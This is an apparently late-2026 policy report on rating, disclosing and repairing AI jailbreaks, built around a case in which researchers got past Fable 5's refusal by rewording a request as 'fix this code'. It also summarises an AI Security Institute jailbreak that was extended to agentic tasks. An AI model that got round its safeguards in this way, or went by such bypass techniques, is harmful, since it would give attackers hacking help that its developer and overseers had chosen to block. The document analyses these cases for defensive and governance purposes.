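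The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Adding them makes sense if each score works roughly like a logarithm. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is the product of four quantities, *G* × *B* × *W* × *D*, one for each axis. Since log(*GBWD*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D*, adding the scores corresponds to multiplying the quantities. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", although assessors choose the scores by judgement, not by precise measurement.

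The scores on each axis are added together unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the finding is CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Without this rule, a widely known, easy-to-use prompt that worked on a hundred tasks could get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new.

The provisional level is a floor. Assessors may raise it but not lower it, and Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for doing so:

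- one particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no quick way to reduce the risk, because the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model;
- the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's worked examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a textbook SQL injection, which inserts commands into a website's database queries, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach the attack.

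### The same answer at two different times

Three other examples involve Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. In two of the examples, a hypothetical jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model can. The attacker gains a great deal, so both cases rate as more severe than the third.

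In the third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

Log4Shell also shows why assessors need discretion to raise a score. A technique that found only this flaw would get zero for breadth, which could make its total misleadingly low. But Anthropic lists new, critical weaknesses in widely used software as a reason to raise a score, and Log4Shell was one in December 2021.

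These cases are easy to judge because either no other tool can find the flaw or every scanner can. Capability gain is harder to judge when a few other models can do a task some of the time, or only after someone points them to the right code.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of Amazon's research. In it, Katie Moussouris describes the report that Anthropic showed her. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and also wrote new code in which they planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. It took them several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

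Moussouris mentions only test scripts, not the exploit code that Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The scripts and the exploit code may be the same thing, because a good way to test a security fix is to run the attack and check that it no longer works.

An attacker could also misuse the repairs. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi describes an attacker asking Fable 5 to fix somebody else's program, then comparing the old and new versions to look for flaws where the code has changed. thezvi doubts that this would be much use, since the attacker would still have to work out what the flaw was and build the exploit. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch.

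To measure the capability gain, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration could produce it: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Haiku models are small and cheap, so Haiku's success suggests that the demonstration was not very difficult. On these results, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

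The vulnerability would look more serious on the other axes. The request worked on several vulnerabilities in different code, so its breadth is above zero, though the researchers did not report getting ransomware or a complete intrusion with it. Its ease of weaponization is probably moderate, because the prompt was trivial but the later steps took manual work. It would get the highest score for discoverability, because anyone might type "fix this code" by accident and Fortune (2026) published the phrase on 15 June. The low rating therefore depends entirely on the capability gain and the tests used to measure it.

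### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Moussouris thinks the finding should not count as a bypass. Defenders need to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and in her view helping with all three is a model's most valuable security work. She argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

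Her argument that the request was useful to defenders is strong, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when asked one way, then revealed them when asked another, so either the refusal or the later answer was a mistake. Anthropic takes a middle position, calling the behaviour a "borderline case" in which the researchers got into the safety margin but didn't reach anything it protects.

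The CJS draft treats the lack of a quick mitigation as a reason to raise a score, so Moussouris's point about repair could count against her argument. It is unclear whether assessors may raise a score for this reason when the finding's capability gain is zero. Anthropic did train a classifier that blocks the technique, but this also caused more ordinary coding requests to be blocked, which is roughly the trade-off she had predicted.

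Officials saw the same change of answer as a failure. Anthropic had told the public that its safeguards made Fable 5 safe to release, and a simple rewording had got past them. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks argued that a bypass which lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Anthropic pointed out that other models could do the same, but this "failed to sway" officials, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June.

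Calling Fable 5 a cyberweapon assumes much of what Sacks needed to prove, since Amazon's researchers got a set of bugs and one demonstration from it. But his argument doesn't depend on those outputs. If safeguards alone keep a dangerous capability from the public, a flaw in them is alarming even before anyone uses it to do harm.

### "Other models can do it"

Anthropic's defence has four premises:

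1. The danger of a jailbreak lies in what it adds to what attackers can already do.
2. Other models can produce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.
3. Attackers can use those other models about as easily and reliably.
4. What the researchers got is a fair sample of what the technique can unlock.

If all four are true, the added risk is small. Both sides seem to agree that added risk is what matters, since the official who told Axios that other companies' models fell short of the bar set by Mythos was also comparing Fable 5 with the alternatives. But the official was considering everything the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was considering what the researchers had made it do.

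Anthropic has fairly good evidence that other models can produce the same outputs. It named the models, and other people with the code could check its claim about what GPT-5.5 can do. But in its announcement, Anthropic didn't give success rates or say whether the models had to search for the flaws or were given the relevant code with little else around it, which would be much easier.

In April, the security company Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to retest vulnerabilities that Mythos had found and that were already public and patched. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) concluded that the main building blocks for this work were already publicly available, but that being able to use them reliably was still an advantage. This is modest evidence, because Vidoc sells security services and tested only known cases. Still, it suggests that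 two models that can both find a known bug may not be equally useful to an attacker who doesn't know where the bugs are.

Access is a weaker objection to Anthropic's argument, because the public could already use the other models on its list. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that Kimi K2.7 is open source, so attackers could still have used it whatever happened to Fable 5. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

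The weakest premise is that the outputs were a fair sample. A researcher who wants to show that a safeguard fails can stop at the first convincing example, which may not be the worst. thezvi relays a version of this objection in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, and the zoo's problem is that the bear got out. thezvi would normally agree, but thinks that in this case nothing had escaped.

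At least one earlier jailbreak became more serious after its first success. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, as reported by CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to agentic work, in which the model carries out many steps on its own. Anyone who assessed that jailbreak on its first day would have underestimated it. "Fix this code" is a different technique and would not necessarily develop in the same way.

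thezvi proposes an experiment that would go a long way towards settling the question. Take valuable real-world software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Ask some people to attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others to attack it using the weaker models, without telling anyone where to look. If the people using Fable 5 do no better, the technique has probably not unlocked the dangerous part of the model. If they do much better, the fact that other models could handle Amazon's examples is beside the point.

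Anthropic's announcement describes no such experiment. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. This makes a low rating the more likely one, though Anthropic is the source for CAISI's view. Nobody had done that work by the afternoon of 12 June. At that point the evidence supported a low rating for the outputs, but there was little evidence about the technique.

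### The moving baseline

If a jailbreak is rated by how much it adds to what other available tools can do, its rating can fall even as attackers become more capable. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model lets attackers find a kind of vulnerability that no other tool can find, so its capability gain is high. Six months later, three rivals release models that find the same kind without a jailbreak, and an identical jailbreak of the first model now scores zero. If every developer compares its flaws with everyone else's products, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total danger rises.

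Developers also help set the baseline against which their own models are judged. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration are Anthropic's. If those models had stricter safeguards, the same output from Fable 5 might have looked more serious. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it decides which searches for vulnerabilities Fable 5 should block, so requests gradually move out of the high-risk group as other models improve.

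FAR.AI found wide gaps between leading models' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes from this that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can access. An attacker can choose whichever model is least protected. If assessors include jailbroken rival models in the baseline, one company's carelessness makes vulnerabilities in other companies' models look less serious.

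An older scoring system works almost the other way round. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives higher scores to techniques that affect more products. Its formula is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects to which someone can adapt the technique, and *F* the average quality of the results. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor in five and one model in ten, the score would fall to about 5.05.

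These approaches suit different decisions. Someone who has to warn the whole industry should worry more about a technique that works everywhere. When the decision is whether to withdraw a single model, the question should be how much attackers would lose, which may be very little if they can switch to another. The moving baseline is a sensible part of a rating for one jailbreak, and the Log4Shell examples would make little sense without it. But it is a poor guide to whether the level of hacking ability available to the public is acceptable, because that level could rise for years without any jailbreak receiving a high score.

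### Who does the scoring

Developers have an interest in low severity scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a framework owned by the companies being assessed will have the same credibility problem as software makers who rate their own flaws. It favors placing the framework with an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8. The author discloses being a founding member of that project, but this doesn't remove the developers' conflict of interest.

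Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but it doesn't help much with the most important judgement, the size of the capability gain, because the assessor chooses that before there is a provisional level. An optimistic developer could choose zero, which would end the process.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA judge severity. They would reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. They would then rate its universality, its depth (whether it works for one exchange, a long conversation or extended agentic work), the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people could obtain it. Anthropic's draft doesn't rate depth separately, even though a model that completes a long attack by itself is much more dangerous than one that answers a single question. Trying variants would also address the worry about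 unrepresentative samples.

Government assessors have interests too. In the Fable 5 case, they belonged to an administration that was in litigation with the company, and the NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before the jailbreak became known. Publishing the tests, or at least letting a second body repeat them, would build more trust than moving the scoring from one party to the other.

### What software security has learned from CVSS

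Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors commonly score their own products under CVSS too. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor issues a base score, which customers then adjust to their own circumstances.

The base score assumes a "reasonable worst-case" exploitation of the flaw with no mitigations in place. The CJS scale would benefit from a similar convention. Assessors would then ask what a competent attacker could plausibly do with "fix this code", and would treat Amazon's few examples as only the start of the evidence. This is close to what the officials were asking. But the worst case would have to be reasonable, so assessors couldn't assume that every bypass exposes everything the model can do.

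CVSS has been less successful for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber complains that CVSS base scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. It cites research in which prioritising by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair requirements for federal agencies on CVSS and adopted a decision method that includes more of the context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

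The CJS draft has some of the same gaps. None of its axes records whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although Anthropic says it would take active attacks into account when responding to the most severe cases. They also don't cover what a particular copy of the model can access. The same prompt might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing but make an agent with access to a company's servers delete data. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to do part of the assessment themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did their part with CVSS.

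### The framework by December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework by early November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to the Forum's, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. Like Anthropic's, the Forum's framework covers only cyber jailbreaks and has a moving baseline. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

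Capability gain has even more influence in this version, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. To award that score, assessors have to compare the jailbroken model with its unprotected version as well as with rival tools, a comparison missing from the public argument in June. For a jailbreak with no capability gain, the Forum recommends ordinary measures such as enforcing the platform's usage policies.

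The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are members, but membership does not mean they use the Forum's proposed common scale to make decisions.

The US government has not said publicly how it would grade a jailbreak. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell what standards the framework set for developers, or whether it included a scale that officials might have used to rate Amazon's finding.

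## Information sharing between finders, developers and governments

In June 2026, Amazon, Anthropic and US officials held different parts of the evidence needed to rate a jailbreak of Fable 5. Information about a model vulnerability can pass from a finder to the developer or a government, from a government to the developer, and from the developer to governments and rival companies. Nearly all of this sharing is voluntary. The laws that require reports mostly apply only after serious harm.

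### Reports from finders to developers

Software researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and give them time to do so before publishing. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact all of them. Since 2020, CERT/CC has run VINCE, a web platform where finders and software makers can work on a case together, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

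AI researchers have kept the private report but changed what it can cover and who receives it. In work published in 2025, Shayne Longpre and others found that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. The FLARE-AI system is an attempt to fix this. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including harmful behaviour that involves no security breach. Because a flaw may affect several developers, a finder can fill in one form and send it to all of them.

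Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Some finders posted their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

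A useful report lets the developer reproduce the failure and judge how far it extends:

| Part of the report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and access route (app, API or another company's product) | Engineers test a different set-up and cannot reproduce the problem |
| Exact prompts, settings and answers | The two sides argue about a description |
| Number of attempts and successes | Engineers try the prompt a few times, see it fail and close the case |
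| What the technique unlocked, and what it failed to unlock | Nobody can tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one |
| Who else knows about it | The developer treats a public technique as a secret |

Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to.

A report of an unreliable jailbreak is more useful if it states how many times the finder tried it and how many attempts succeeded. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and an engineer tries it five times, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the engineer will probably decide that the report was wrong. A finder can prevent this mistake by writing "10 successes in 200 attempts".

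Failed requests are also informative. If a finder reports that a technique gets a model to find bugs but that the model still refuses to write ransomware, the developer knows roughly how far the weakness extends.

A form that asks for all this may discourage finders from reporting. Among the 12 systems, form length ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the one run by MITRE, a US research nonprofit. FLARE-AI shows up to 30 fields, depending on what the finder has already entered, but requires only six. Researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed what confused them. The designers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

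Evidence of a vulnerability can itself be dangerous or illegal. Possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse can be a crime even for someone who wants to report the model that made them, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept the material and directs those cases to the appropriate authorities. To avoid spreading weapons instructions, a finder can send the developer the prompt with a redacted answer, as Barton-Cooper did with xAI. The developer can then generate the full answer on its own machines.

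Finders in the United States also have limited legal protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. But the law firm K&L Gates points out that any administration can change this policy, and that it doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or states from applying their own laws.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. These changes should help prevent reports from going unanswered, as Barton-Cooper's did at xAI, but only for finders who know the channels exist.

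### Reports from finders to governments

A finder may go to the government because the developer doesn't answer, or because the danger extends well beyond the developer's customers. Amazon went to both the developer and the government, which was reasonable because the Treasury was already worried about banks. But a phone call between executives and senior officials conveys alarm much better than details such as how often a technique works. Officials need the written report, and people who can test its claims, before they can tell a weak safeguard from a dangerous capability.

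According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC's form accepts vulnerabilities in any company's system and allows anonymous reports. A researcher who has a jailbreak can therefore report it to CERT/CC, which has begun to handle AI flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a form for security incidents, but the United States has no well-known public office whose main job is to receive reports about AI models.

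On 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* lists the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, validating the findings, and prioritizing repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, was already taking in vulnerabilities.

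Gold Eagle is meant to handle the many bugs that AI models find in other people's software. It collects AI-generated reports, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and sends selected ones to VINCE, where CERT/CC can work with the companies that have to fix the bugs. The process uses AI models as tools, and a senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that models such as Mythos would help look for bugs.

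Neither the launch announcement nor the published descriptions of the order mention reports about the models themselves. Some model vulnerabilities would probably fit Gold Eagle anyway, such as the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which were partly conventional software bugs. "Fix this code" would fit badly, because only the developer can change the model and there is no patch to send to thousands of software users. Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse and listed this under sharing information on safeguards, but that doesn't make Gold Eagle a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

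A later framework may include a channel for reporting jailbreaks, but outsiders can't check. The same executive order called for a separate, voluntary process through which developers give the government early access to powerful models. Officials reviewed a draft of the framework with several companies on 4 August, and a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful attended. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Even if the framework includes a reporting channel, university researchers who haven't heard of it can't use it.

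In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The reports go to the board, and the published description includes no promise to tell the government about jailbreaks. The accord creates no legal duties.

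Companies that share information with Gold Eagle rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If its conditions are met, the law protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the threat information they share, and exempts that information from public records requests. The law has lapsed several times since September 2025. It now runs until 11 December 2026, but a defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that a lapse would undermine Gold Eagle.

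Even while the law is in force, it is unclear how much it would help someone reporting a jailbreak. It covers indicators of cyber threats and measures to defend against them. A prompt that makes a model write exploits might qualify, but one that makes it produce nerve agent recipes seems much further from what Congress intended.

### What governments tell developers

Government testers often know more about a model than any outside finder. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with several large developers. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes the agreements with those three companies, which cover testing before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Testers can then compare that version with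 a jailbroken copy of the public one to measure how much of the hidden ability the jailbreak exposes.

UK AISI also works with developers by agreement, and its findings reach them. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes the institute's jailbreak and how that jailbreak grew from single exchanges to agentic work.

Intelligence agencies have less reason to be open. The June order requires the NSA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the agency will inform developers of its assessments only "as appropriate". A company may decline to give the government early access, but it can't opt out of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the test that determines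 whether its model is covered.

Governments can defend keeping a benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. It is harder to justify withholding a specific vulnerability from the developer, which needs the prompt, the answer and the version of the model. Officials can usually share these without revealing their methods, because the developer doesn't need to know which agency found the flaw or why that agency was looking. If a prompt contains classified knowledge, officials could show it to the developer's employees who have security clearances.

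Government testers may be able to report a vulnerability in a hosted model without copying out the evidence. A tester could give Anthropic an account name and a time, and its engineers could find the exchange in the company's stored traffic.

Fear of leaks is a good reason to limit how many people learn about a jailbreak, but not to keep it from the developer, who is usually the only one able to fix a hosted model. Delay in telling the developer also gives others more time to find the same technique.

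An agency might also want to keep a flaw secret so that it can exploit it. Intelligence services do this with some software vulnerabilities, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose. A US agency should have less reason to do this with a model hosted by an American company, because the developer can see the traffic and the government can ask for a version without safeguards. A jailbreak of a foreign company's model could be more useful, particularly if an adversary had built that model into its own systems. It is therefore unwise to let the agency that would exploit a flaw decide alone whether to report it.

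These reasons explain little about June 2026. Officials wanted Anthropic to repair the flaw, so they were not keeping it for later use. Amazon had already told the company about its finding, so confirming that the order rested on that report would have revealed very little. If the government's own tests had found something worse, officials did have something to protect, but Anthropic also had a greater need to know, because it could not repair a weakness that nobody had shown it.

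### What Anthropic promised the government

When it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments:

- **Early access.** Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test them.
- **Notice and new safeguards.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. It will also send officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
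- **Joint research.** It will set up teams for shared government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary rules for security and testing.

The promise to share new safeguards is especially useful, because a government tester that gets only a description of a fix has to trust the company that it works. The promise of notice is limited, because Anthropic gives no deadline in hours or days and decides which jailbreaks are "significant".

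Amazon's finding would rate only CJS-0 on Anthropic's own results, so a company that followed the commitment faithfully could decide not to report it, even though it led to the suspension. The separate promise in Lutnick's letter to tell the government about malicious activity wouldn't clearly cover the finding either, because Amazon's researchers had no malicious purpose.

A better rule would require the developer to report any confirmed bypass of a safeguard it had cited as a reason the model was safe to release, and to include its severity rating. Officials would get more minor reports, but they could sort them by rating. They would also hear about these bypasses first from the developer, with its evidence, rather than from another company's chief executive.

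### Reporting duties in law

California, New York and the European Union have set duties for developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, share most of their definitions. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

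| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | A serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
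| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

In California, the time allowed for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. In New York, it can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York's governor signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk.

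Both state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test and reports privately, and that nobody has used to hurt anyone, fits none of these three.

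The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an injury, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. In an ordinary jailbreak the user deceives the model, so this kind doesn't apply either. Neither law would require a report even for Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak of xAI's model, which produced chemical weapon instructions, unless somebody used the instructions and caused a catastrophe.

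The EU code also doesn't require developers to report most jailbreaks. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A safeguard that fails in a researcher's test causes none of these. An attack that used a hijacked agent to break into a customer's systems might count as a cybersecurity breach, but the report would come only after the customer had been harmed.

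The state laws could still apply indirectly to a harmless jailbreak. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company whose framework promises to report serious jailbreaks could face a penalty for not reporting one. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule if it knew of a universal jailbreak but kept telling the public that nobody had found one.

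These laws also differ from the severity scale in the last section in how they treat other models. They exclude information a model provides if the public can get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook, but not if the only other source is another company's AI model. If a jailbreak led to a catastrophe, Anthropic's point that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results would therefore not release a developer from its duties under either law.

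The industry thinks near misses should be shared through voluntary channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which follows an event and usually goes from a company to an authority. The Forum argues that a very broad reporting duty would give officials more reports than they can handle and make companies afraid to share early warnings.

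Its members would have to make those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. The argument about volume is still good for minor jailbreaks, which are very common, but it is much weaker for universal jailbreaks of leading models, which are rare enough that a regulator could read every report.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests and let officials share them with other parts of government. California must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Members of the public can also use the states' reporting systems, but these are for critical safety incidents, so a researcher's report of a harmless jailbreak would again be out of scope.

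### Who should warn rival developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but the first developer to learn of it may have commercial reasons not to warn competitors. A warning helps competitors fix their products and may reveal something about how the sender's safeguards work. Competitors could also use it in their advertising. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

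In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities. The six firms taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks. This report and the survey can both be right, because the exchange is confidential and the survey looked mainly at reporting systems that outsiders can use.

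The agreement deals with rivalry by letting recipients use shared information only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards, testing their models or detecting attacks. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures for how many warnings they sent or how quickly anyone acted on them.

A bigger limitation is that the six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. When the Forum's members warn each other, the companies outside may be left with the weakest safeguards. The Forum planned in February to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

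Sharing a jailbreak with more organisations makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation that receives it has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. With 50 recipients, it is about 64%. The full prompt should therefore go only to developers whose models are affected, which means somebody has to test which models those are before deciding whom to tell.

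The finder is badly placed to test a jailbreak on other companies' models. They may not have access to every model, and some companies forbid such tests in their terms of use. FLARE-AI makes it easier to send the same report to many companies, but the finder still has to choose which ones. The developer that first confirms a jailbreak knows more than the finder, but it may be reluctant to run attacks on a competitor's product, and the competitor may distrust its motives.

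CAISI has the expertise and has agreements with several leading developers, including xAI. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models offline after a finding of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear a penalty. Since June, they have had reason to worry that a frank report to CAISI could reach the officials who write export control letters.

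CERT/CC is probably the best coordinator, because it has spent decades handling flaws that affect many companies and has no power to punish them. The developer that confirms a jailbreak should send it to CERT/CC by default. CERT/CC should then check which other models the jailbreak affects, with technical help from CAISI where needed, and warn their developers. CERT/CC would need more staff who understand language models, and some foreign developers might hesitate to reply because the US defence department sponsors the institute that runs it.

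Before warning other developers, the coordinator also has to establish that their models share the flaw. GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs as Fable 5, but if OpenAI allows GPT-5.5 to look for such bugs, there is no safeguard to bypass. OpenAI would need a warning only if the bypass technique also got GPT-5.5 to do something OpenAI meant to block.

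## Repairing a released model and verifying the repair

Once a developer can reproduce a jailbreak of a hosted model, it can respond in several ways and often uses more than one. The table lists the main ones, roughly from fastest to slowest. Developers publish few repair times, so most of the speeds are estimates.

| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Harmless use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Minutes to hours | One attacker, until they open another account | Everything an innocent user does, if the ban is a mistake |
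| Block a known pattern | Hours | The exact technique and close copies | Very little, if honest users rarely write the pattern |
| Widen a classifier's safety margin | Hours to days | Attacks that the classifier already finds slightly suspicious | A lot |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Hours to days, if the routing exists | Access to the stronger model's abilities | Little outright, but users get worse answers |
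| Switch off a feature | Hours to days | Every attack that needs the feature | All use of the feature |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The technique and variants that resemble the training examples | More or less than before, depending on the training |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Possibly a broad class of attacks | Hard to predict |

### Quick mitigations

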